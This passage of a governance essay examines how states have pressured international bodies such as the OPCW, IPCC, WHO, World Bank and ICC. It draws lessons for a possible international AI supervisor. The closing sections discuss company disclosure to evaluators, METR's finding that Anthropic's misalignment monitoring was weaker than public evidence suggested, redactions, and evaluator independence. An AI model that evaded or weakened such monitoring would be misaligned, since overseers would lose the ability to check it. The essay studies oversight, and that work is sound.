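Staff tend to have more control over the agenda, and individual states more power to block decisions, than the rules give them. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because Lall counted a power as absent if the rules did not mention it. Overall, formal and actual autonomy were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. His earlier article on 53 organisations found a weak positive link.

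Of the two kinds of autonomy, only actual autonomy predicted performance. After allowing for the number of members, their political differences and the range of subjects the institution dealt with, Lall estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in actual autonomy would lift an institution from the middle of the performance ranking to the 74th percentile. The same increase in formal autonomy would lift it only to the 52nd. For example, the FAO and the WFP both have strong formal autonomy, but the WFP has far more autonomy in practice, and it ranked 11th of the 54 institutions on the donors' ratings while the FAO ranked 44th.

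Donors may favour institutions that obey them, but this would weaken Lall's result rather than produce it. Reverse causation is a more serious worry, since states may give more freedom to organisations that already perform well. Lall used a statistical method designed to separate the two directions and found effects both ways, though the effect of autonomy on performance was more consistent. However, the method assumes that an institution's partnerships with charities, companies and other outsiders improve its performance only by protecting its autonomy. In his earlier article, Lall acknowledged that such partners might also help directly, by supplying skills and resources the organisation lacked.

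The finding may not hold for an AI supervisor. The sample does not include the IAEA, ICAO or the International Maritime Organization, and only about a quarter of the institutions in it monitor whether states comply with rules. Those that do tend to have less actual autonomy, although the difference was no longer statistically clear once Lall allowed for other factors. He suggests that states can control monitoring more easily because it is easy to observe. The earlier article is more encouraging, because organisations with technically complex work had more autonomy. An AI supervisor would do both kinds of work. Its expertise might protect it from most members but would protect it less from a state with its own leading AI laboratories.

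Lall also counts non-state funding as a source of autonomy, because he is interested in independence from states. If AI companies paid half of a supervisor's budget, its score would rise even as it became more dependent on the companies it was meant to check. A body that can run a good vaccination programme may also still be unable to tell a great power that its newest model is unsafe. Lall's evidence is a good reason not to rely on treaty language alone, but it doesn't establish how much independence an AI inspectorate would have.

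### Three test cases

Suppose a supervisor's scientists conclude that a model has crossed the threshold for carrying out a cyberattack unaided, and its board of states unanimously rejects the finding. The vote may be independent of any single state, but not of the member states together, because they make up the board. The members may all want cheap access to the model, but they may also be right, since scientists make mistakes. Whether the findings were independent depends on what the board rejected. If it accepted the finding but declined to restrict the model, it made a political choice its members are entitled to make. If it declared the test result false without giving a scientific reason, or stopped the scientists from publishing it, the findings were not independent.

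A government might lend the supervisor an inspector and go on paying her salary. A ban on instructions like the one in Article 100 would not necessarily prevent this, because paying her is not instructing her. Even if she has sworn to take no instructions and receives none, she knows that her ministry will decide on her next promotion. Her independence from that government is weak when she inspects its companies or those of its main rival, but much less doubtful when she inspects a country in which it has no particular interest. She may be honest, but a state that receives a damaging report from her cannot be sure of that. Refusing such loans, however, could leave the supervisor short of experts if it could not afford its own.

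An expert panel whose members all work for AI companies could be completely independent of governments and have more expertise than any other panel. If its members came from rival companies, no single company could control it, but the members would share an interest in light inspections and in thresholds that their current products do not cross. Political scientists would call the panel captured if it came to serve that interest instead of its mandate. The UN panel's limit of two members per affiliation prevents one company from dominating it, but that limit alone would let 20 companies fill all 40 seats if their employees came from enough countries.

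## How states have put pressure on international bodies

Member states can replace an official who refuses to take their instructions, even when a rule such as Article 100 of the UN Charter bans outside instructions. They can also stop paying their contributions, rewrite a report's summary, let an investigation's mandate run out, or cut off an official's access to her bank. They can refuse to admit inspectors, as Syria did after 2008, or vote against appointing a body's members, as the United States did with the UN's AI panel.

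### Removing the head of an inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that states comply with the treaty banning those weapons. It resembles a possible AI supervisor more closely than most international bodies do, because its inspectors visit private companies' chemical plants as well as government sites. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term due to end in May 2005.

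Bustani encouraged developing countries to take a full part in the organisation. According to the Acronym Institute (2002), a disarmament research group, he also wanted Iraq to join, although successive US governments had treated it as an outcast. On 28 February 2002 the US representative criticised his management and asked him to resign. The State Department then circulated a paper with 30 complaints, according to the institute. The American grievances included poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale.

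Bustani refused to resign, so the United States asked two OPCW organs in turn to act against him. The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, which ruled on his later appeal, records the votes.

| | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, March 2002 (call to resign) | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28, two-thirds of all 41 members | Failed |
| Conference of member states, 22 April 2002 (dismissal) | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37, two-thirds of those voting for or against | Passed |

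Both outcomes depended on how each organ counted abstentions. An abstention had the same effect as a vote against in the Council but did not affect the result in the Conference. The March motion would have passed under the Conference's rule, since 17 of the 22 votes cast were in favour. The April motion would have needed the support of 97 of the OPCW's 145 members under the Council's rule, about twice as many as voted for it.

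Brugger (2002) reported that many European countries and India backed Bustani's dismissal, while Brazil, Russia, China, Mexico, Iran, Cuba and Belarus opposed it. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and Bustani alleged that it had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW's *First Special Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2002) records that, after the vote, the chairman of the Conference said the OPCW had become one of the foremost disarmament organisations under Bustani.

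The pressure may have affected Bustani's conduct before anyone voted. A speaker who opposed him at the special session quoted a paper that Bustani had given to the United States alone on 5 April, according to the text of the speech published by the Acronym Institute. In the paper, Bustani offered to designate an American official and suggested looking for ways to make the session unnecessary. The speaker wanted him dismissed and had reason to pick damaging passages, but a director who makes such an offer to one member has already given up some of his independence.

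Bustani appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision. The judges replied that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the reasons are political. In July 2003 they set the dismissal aside. They held that members could not have unlimited power to dismiss an organisation's head, because that would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal in exceptional cases, but only after the official had defended himself before an independent and impartial body.

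The tribunal faulted the Conference for giving extremely vague reasons for dismissing Bustani and for denying him a proper hearing. It did not decide whether the American complaints about his management were true, or whether the United States had threatened to withhold money. It ordered the OPCW to pay his salary up to May 2005, less what he had already received on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he intended to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries.

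He did not return to office. He had not asked for reinstatement, and his successor, the Argentine diplomat Rogelio Pfirter, whose appointment OPCW (2002) announced on 25 July, had been in the post for almost a year. The OPCW paid the compensation, so the money came from all its members, including those that had voted to keep him. A government that wants a director gone quickly can therefore bear only part of the expense of an unlawful dismissal.

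### Choosing a different person

A state can avoid this legal problem by waiting until the official's term ends. Robert Watson, a US atmospheric scientist, had chaired the climate panel, the IPCC, since 1996 and had spoken out about the dangers of fossil fuels. In a February 2001 memo to the White House, the oil company ExxonMobil asked, "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" The campaign group NRDC obtained the memo through a freedom-of-information request and published it in *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002).

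The US government did not renominate Watson and instead supported India's nominee, the engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri. On 19 April 2002, three days before the vote on Bustani, the panel's members voted by secret ballot. A candidate needed 67 votes to win. The IPCC's *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session* (2003) records 76 for Pachauri, 49 for Watson and seven for José Goldemberg of Brazil, with one invalid slip.

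It is unclear how much the memo mattered. White House officials told The New York Times that it had not affected their decisions, and ExxonMobil told BBC News that it had only passed on a document that none of its employees had written. Harlan Watson, who led the US delegation, said developing countries had put forward a very strong candidate and deserved a chance, according to CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*. Many governments did want a developing country's candidate to have the post. Britain proposed that the two men share it, but developing countries rejected this.

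Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) reports that delegates at the meeting gave other reasons for the American vote. They thought the United States wanted better relations with India and expected the panel to have less influence in American politics under a non-American chair. The American vote alone could not have changed the result, since Pachauri had nine more votes than he needed, but a US nomination might have brought Watson votes from other countries.

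The panel stated its conclusion about the cause of global warming more firmly under its new chair. In 2001, under Watson, it had judged it "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely" (more than 90%). The panel shared the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and its members re-elected Pachauri by acclamation in 2008 (IISD, 2008). Hundreds of scientists assessed the evidence, and the chair could not have rewritten their conclusions alone.

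Five states have much more control over the choice of a UN Secretary-General. The Security Council recommends one candidate to the General Assembly, and a recommendation needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. In 1996 the United States blocked a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other 14 members supported.

The Council tests candidates in secret straw polls, in which each member marks every name "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In October 2026, for the first time in the current race, the permanent members used ballots of a different colour. All seven candidates received at least one "discourage" from a permanent member, according to Africanews' *All seven candidates to lead UN receive Security Council veto* (2026). The Council held its tenth poll on 30 November, and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed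 on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for the four leading contenders:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the "discourage" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan would already have enough votes if no state had a veto. António Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and UN officials preparing for a vacancy have considered appointing an acting chief or extending his term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). His request for a framework to manage AI risks may therefore pass to an acting chief.

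Grossi's candidacy raises a different problem because he is the Director General of the IAEA. To become UN Secretary-General, he needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, and several of them have strong views about what his inspectors report on Iran. There is no sign that this has affected the agency's reports, and three permanent members oppose him anyway, though the ballot is secret and their reasons are unknown. But states deciding whether to trust an inspectorate will notice if its head is seeking a post that other states can veto.

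### Withholding money and leaving

The World Health Organization (WHO) shows how a body can come to depend on its donors. Members' assessed contributions covered only 16% of its budget in 2020 and 2021. Most of the rest came from voluntary gifts, which donors largely earmarked for particular diseases or countries. A donor who pays for polio vaccines influences how many people the WHO has available to investigate a new virus, though it cannot dictate what the WHO publishes about that virus. In 2022 the members agreed to raise assessed contributions in stages to half of the core budget, by 2031 at the latest.

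The United States was the WHO's largest donor, providing around 18% of its money. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it the following January, before it took effect. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed a new order to withdraw. He objected to the WHO's handling of Covid-19 and to the size of the American contribution compared with China's. He also complained that the organisation had failed to show independence from its member states' political influence. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress had reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if the country paid what it owed for the current year. The United States left with about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid.

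The American decision led the WHO's members to cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. They also raised assessed contributions by 20%, as they had planned before the decision. By late 2025 the organisation expected to lose about a quarter of its staff within months.

The withdrawal was less effective as a way to change what the WHO said, because the United States gave up its vote in the World Health Assembly and could no longer threaten to leave. A large donor has the most influence while the secretariat still hopes to keep it, so WHO officials may have been under more pressure in the years between the first notice and the final departure than afterward. They had reason to be careful with the United States throughout that time, though it would be hard to prove that they softened any particular statement as a result.

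### Editing the experts' text

Governments can also change a finding before publication, sometimes legitimately. The IPCC's full reports run to thousands of pages, so most politicians rely on a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates approve that summary line by line, by consensus, in a meeting with the scientists who drafted it. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which the delegates accept as a whole and do not edit.

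In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve a summary on ways of reducing emissions. Several governments objected to charts that grouped countries by income and showed how quickly emissions were rising in middle-income countries, and the charts were removed. Robert Stavins, an American economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates and scientists had deleted almost 75% of the section drawn from his chapter to get it approved, including anything that made any government uncomfortable.

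The deleted material remained in the full report, where a determined reader could find it. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to disown the summary later, because they have accepted every sentence. But the process also lets any government in the room, however small, remove a true statement by refusing to agree to it.

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank because investors and newspapers paid attention to it. In 2017 the draft ranking put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had already complained to the Bank's leaders that the report did not reflect China's reforms. Staff reviewed the Chinese data, secretly changed several inputs, and published a ranking that put China 78th again.

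The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In September 2021 the firm attributed the changes to pressure from senior aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers. When the changes were made, the Bank was asking its members for $13 billion in new capital and needed China's support. The firm also described irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in a later edition. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, denied wrongdoing. The Fund's board kept her in office after finding that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

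The Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* the same month. In 2024 it began a replacement, *Business Ready*, which at first covered 50 economies and had no overall ranking. According to WilmerHale's lawyers, the Bank's own managers had pressed for a better result for China while asking it for money. Their account did not depend on anyone in Beijing having ordered a change, so a ban on instructions from governments would have done little to prevent this. The full story took almost four years to become public.

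### Letting a mandate run out

In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The investigation needed the Council's approval to continue beyond November 2017. On 24 October, two days before the investigators were due to report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a one-year extension. The investigators then held the Syrian government, Russia's ally, responsible for the attack. Russia vetoed a second draft on 16 November and, the next day, a third that would have extended the mandate by only 30 days. Each draft had the support of 11 or 12 of the Council's 15 members.

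Russia argued that the investigation was unprofessional, pointing out that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. A better investigation would have answered that objection, but the vetoes ended the investigation altogether. The UN never withdrew its report on Khan Shaykhun.

Other states then moved the work to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. Abstentions do not count in OPCW votes, a rule that had allowed the United States to remove Bustani and now allowed a majority to outvote Russia. The team set up to identify the users reported in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah. In 2021 the OPCW's members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote.

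The substitute came after a seven-month gap in which no international body had a mandate to assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria. During that gap, chlorine killed dozens of people in the town of Douma, and the OPCW's team did not name the Syrian air force as responsible until January 2023. The OPCW also cannot order sanctions on states, which only the Security Council can do.

Russia used its veto in much the same way over North Korea. Since 2009 a panel of up to eight experts had helped the Security Council monitor its sanctions on that country. By 2024 the experts were examining reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's yearly renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. Its diplomats said the sanctions were outdated and should have an end date. The panel closed on 30 April.

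That October, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team can draw on its members' intelligence services, but the other ten countries are all American allies or close partners. Russia and China can therefore dismiss its findings as partisan more easily than they could dismiss those of a panel they had helped to appoint.

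Russia could close the panel with one veto because the panel's mandate expired unless the Council renewed it. The sanctions have no expiry date and are still in force. Russia could not end them alone, because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. A state with a veto can therefore end any arrangement that needs renewal and preserve any that continues by default.

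### Punishing judges and prosecutors

The United States has gone further against the International Criminal Court (ICC) than any state did in the other cases. The Court, in The Hague, tries people accused of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Its 125 member states do not include the United States, China, Russia or Israel. Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, it can prosecute anybody for crimes committed on a member's territory, even if the suspect's own country has not joined. It has issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza and for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Both men deny the accusations.

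US officials object that a treaty should not expose citizens of countries that never joined it to prosecution. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the Court "corrupt and fatally politicized" in the US State Department's *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026). The Court's supporters reply that a foreigner who commits a crime in a country is normally subject to that country's law, and that the country can pass the case on to a court it has joined. Reasonable lawyers take both positions. However, the penalties target individuals for particular decisions rather than the Court's general rules on jurisdiction.

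President Trump signed the order behind the penalties in February 2025. It allows sanctions on foreigners who take part in ICC cases against Americans, or against citizens of certain allies, when the suspect's country has not consented. People under sanctions may not enter the United States or use American financial services. By August 2026 they included nine of the Court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and a trial lawyer, according to ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer* (2026). Rubio (2025) says in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* that two judges were sanctioned partly because they had voted three days earlier to reject an Israeli appeal.

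In July 2026 Rubio said the United States would take the International Criminal Court apart "brick by brick, if necessary". It cannot do so directly, because only the Court's members can dissolve it, according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026). On 9 October the US government imposed sanctions on the Court as a whole. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that a temporary licence lets Americans continue most ordinary business with the Court until 7 April 2027, which the State Department said would give member states time to address its concerns. The expiry date is in effect a deadline for the members, and the department can bring it forward or push it back depending on what they offer.

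The sanctions have made the Court's work harder. It has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, ended a contract with a French insurer and paid staff part of their 2026 salaries early, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. It most urgently needs a bank, and diplomats have discussed whether the European Central Bank could handle its money. A partner organisation pulled out of a project to provide medical care for victims, delaying it by more than a year. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) explains that member states moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants out.

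That assembly opened on 30 November and runs until 7 December. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) reports that its members are working out how to negotiate with the United States and who should do it, but do not expect to agree this week on what to offer. Diplomats have suggested exempting soldiers on international missions and clarifying whether the Court can prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) argues that concessions like these would effectively let the US government decide whom the Court may prosecute.

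Amending the Rome Statute would take longer than the deadline allows. Two-thirds of the members would have to adopt the change, and for most provisions seven-eighths, or 110 of the 125, would then have to ratify it. Infokava cites an estimate that the first vote could not come before December 2027, eight months after the licence expires. The members could issue an agreed interpretation sooner, so any concession is more likely to be a "clarification".

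So far the Court has not given way on the cases themselves. The warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, were still outstanding when the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, addressed the UN General Assembly in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*. The trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte began on the day the assembly opened. But six states had told the Court they were leaving, and a seventh had begun the process of leaving. Diplomats said both the United States and Russia were pressing others to follow.

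Three sanctioned judges are also suing in American courts to overturn both the penalties and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reports that it and three other organisations filed their own challenge on 11 August.

The Court may have resisted pressure less well in an earlier investigation. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the Court's prosecutor over an investigation of possible crimes in Afghanistan, including some by American forces. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September a new prosecutor said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give lower priority to the allegations against Americans, citing limited resources and the scale of the other crimes. The sanctions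 had ended by then, so they may not have influenced his decision, but an official who expected them to return would have had good reason to choose the same priorities.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What it took | Immediate result | What happened to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bustani, OPCW | Two-thirds of votes cast | Dismissed | None was directly at issue |
| Watson, IPCC | A majority in a secret ballot | Replaced | They became stronger |
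| UN Secretary-General | One veto | No successor yet | None was at issue |
| WHO | One donor's decision to leave | Budget cut by a fifth | No known change |
| IPCC summary, 2014 | One objection | Text deleted | Survived in the full report |
| *Doing Business* | Pressure from the Bank's managers | China kept its rank | Altered, then corrected three years later |
| Syria investigation | One veto | Closed | Stood, and a new team added more |
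| North Korea panel | One veto | Closed | Stood, and allies continued the work |
| ICC | Control of banks and software | Work disrupted | Warrants still in force |

Pressure was effective at removing people, money and mandates, but much less effective at undoing a conclusion that experts had already published. Governments or managers changed the text itself in two cases, the IPCC summary and *Doing Business*, both before publication. Readers could compare the IPCC summary with the full report at once, but they had nothing to compare with the false *Doing Business* ranking, which stood until the Bank corrected it in December 2020.

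Even a published finding that survives political pressure may have little effect. The Security Council did not punish Syria for Khan Shaykhun, and the ICC's warrants depend on states being willing to make arrests. Closing an investigative body also prevents an unknown number of future findings. The OPCW's members replaced the Syrian investigation because most of them wanted a replacement and another organisation was ready to do the work. If the closed body had been the only one with access to the evidence, as an AI inspectorate inside a data centre might be, outsiders would have found it much harder to replace.

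Only a great power can use some of these means, such as the Security Council veto. The United States can impose damaging sanctions on the ICC, which it has not joined, because banks and software companies around the world depend on American business. Russia has put ICC officials on its wanted list, but it cannot cut them off from their banks in Europe. Any member can leave an organisation, but the threat to leave is serious only if that member pays a large share of the budget.

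Smaller states can use some of the other means of pressure. For example, any government can object to a line in an IPCC summary. The United States had only one vote in the Conference, so it needed other states' support to remove Bustani. Its share of the budget and its alliances probably helped it win the other 47 votes, but those states could have refused, as members of the Executive Council had a month earlier.

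Great powers that disagree on many other issues may unite against a body that could act against any of them. In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a declaration that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", according to Human Rights Watch.

These well-known episodes were chosen because votes, judgments or leaked papers make it possible to reconstruct them. They do not show how often pressure succeeds, because cases where private pressure worked rarely become public, and neither do the many cases where a director ignored it and nothing further happened. Comparisons between means of pressure are also uncertain, because a government may turn to an open veto or sanctions only after private persuasion has failed.

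## Pressures specific to AI: two leading states and a few companies

When American sanctions threatened its access to software, the International Criminal Court switched to open-source programs. An AI supervisor would find switching harder, because it would need frontier models for its own work. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face, and a permanent inspectorate would have far more to read. It could rent a model from one of the companies it inspected, or run an open-weight model on its own chips, but a great power could cut off access to the rented model or the supply of chips.

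The United States and China have most of the computing power, so limits on training would mainly affect them. Other members would have few people who could tell whether those two were weakening the rules. A former OECD official pointed out in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. A delegate from such a country might have to ask the American delegation, or a company, what a test result meant.

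### What the companies let outsiders see

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, leaving some examples out of the public version. The report said that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who work for METR, read the internal version and assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

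The withheld examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's document. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company will therefore sometimes allow criticism. It might be less willing to publish a finding that one of its models was too dangerous to release, especially just before selling shares to the public, as Anthropic was about to do.

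Both leading American developers have since opened their offices to evaluators. On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The table compares the terms for two evaluators, METR's team at Anthropic (announced on 15 October) and Apollo Research at OpenAI (announced on 16 November).

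| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months |
| Records and systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | What they need to test four agreed claims about agreed models and periods |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | Only with staff OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
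| Publication | No veto | Apollo reaches and publishes its own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, and METR can object in public | Confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify this. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

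OpenAI's terms are tighter. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation, and evaluators cannot read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask for a delay in publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

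These terms make it hard for a worried employee to speak confidentially. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. All three said the new structure would make it easy for the company to hide things, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

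A delay matters more when models improve quickly. METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, in a project separate from the new scheme. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). At double speed, a report published three months late misses the amount of progress that used to take six months. Anthropic had also finished training three models since July that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so a supervisor that tested only released models would have missed them.

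METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but thought that publishing a recipe for faster progress would make the risks worse. His reason is a good one, and companies would often give it to an international supervisor. Anthropic would have even more reason to withhold evidence from such a body, because its board would include the governments of Anthropic's foreign competitors.

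METR and Anthropic also disagreed about an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If two well-informed parties can disagree about this, a governing board could choose whichever answer suited its members.

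Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to act as a check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit, though METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The last objection is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those examiners.

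The companies may also outspend a public inspectorate. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than half of what Chesterman gave as the IAEA's budget. A new supervisor would have to compete with them for the few available experts. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

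### Rules that suit the leading companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for common standards. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, reports that some observers suspect them of seeking regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, the expense would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $10 billion and 20% for one that earned $50 million. If that drove the smaller company out of the market, the larger one might gain more than it had spent on audits.

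The article's author replied that the case for regulation does not depend on what chief executives want, because a technology with such wide effects should not be subject only to a few companies' internal policies and the competition between them. This is a sound answer to anyone who opposes all regulation because Altman supports some. Companies' motives still matter when governments choose between rules, because a company's draft may contain exemptions or costs that an outsider would not notice. Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by reserving the heaviest duties for large ones, as the American state laws do.

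A company can also benefit from rules that are too weak. A bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but such a company may still prefer a regulator that seldom overrules it.

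Companies can influence what governments discuss before anyone drafts a rule. According to an article in IPS Journal criticizing the Security Council's September meeting, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry, apart from member states' delegates. No woman spoke, and nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke except as a state's representative. The Council could have invited Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio. Speakers said little about unemployment, discrimination or children's mental health.

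The Council had a reason to hear the executives, who know things about their models that nobody else does. Its mandate of peace and security would also have narrowed the discussion no matter who spoke. But a supervisor that relied on the same few people to identify dangers might never look for the ones they had missed.

### When a government claims the technology for itself

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to military systems. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to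 one to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason to avoid a supplier that could restrict its tools during a war. But the developers who signed the Paris Call promised to ensure they could interrupt their models, and a supervisor would probably require the same. A company might then have to choose between the supervisor's rules and its government's contracts. The treaty could exempt military models, but a government could then avoid inspection of its most dangerous work by calling it military.

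The dispute may also discourage other companies from helping a supervisor that Washington opposes. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's public stance in February could have seriously damaged the company's future. A smaller developer might not take that risk.

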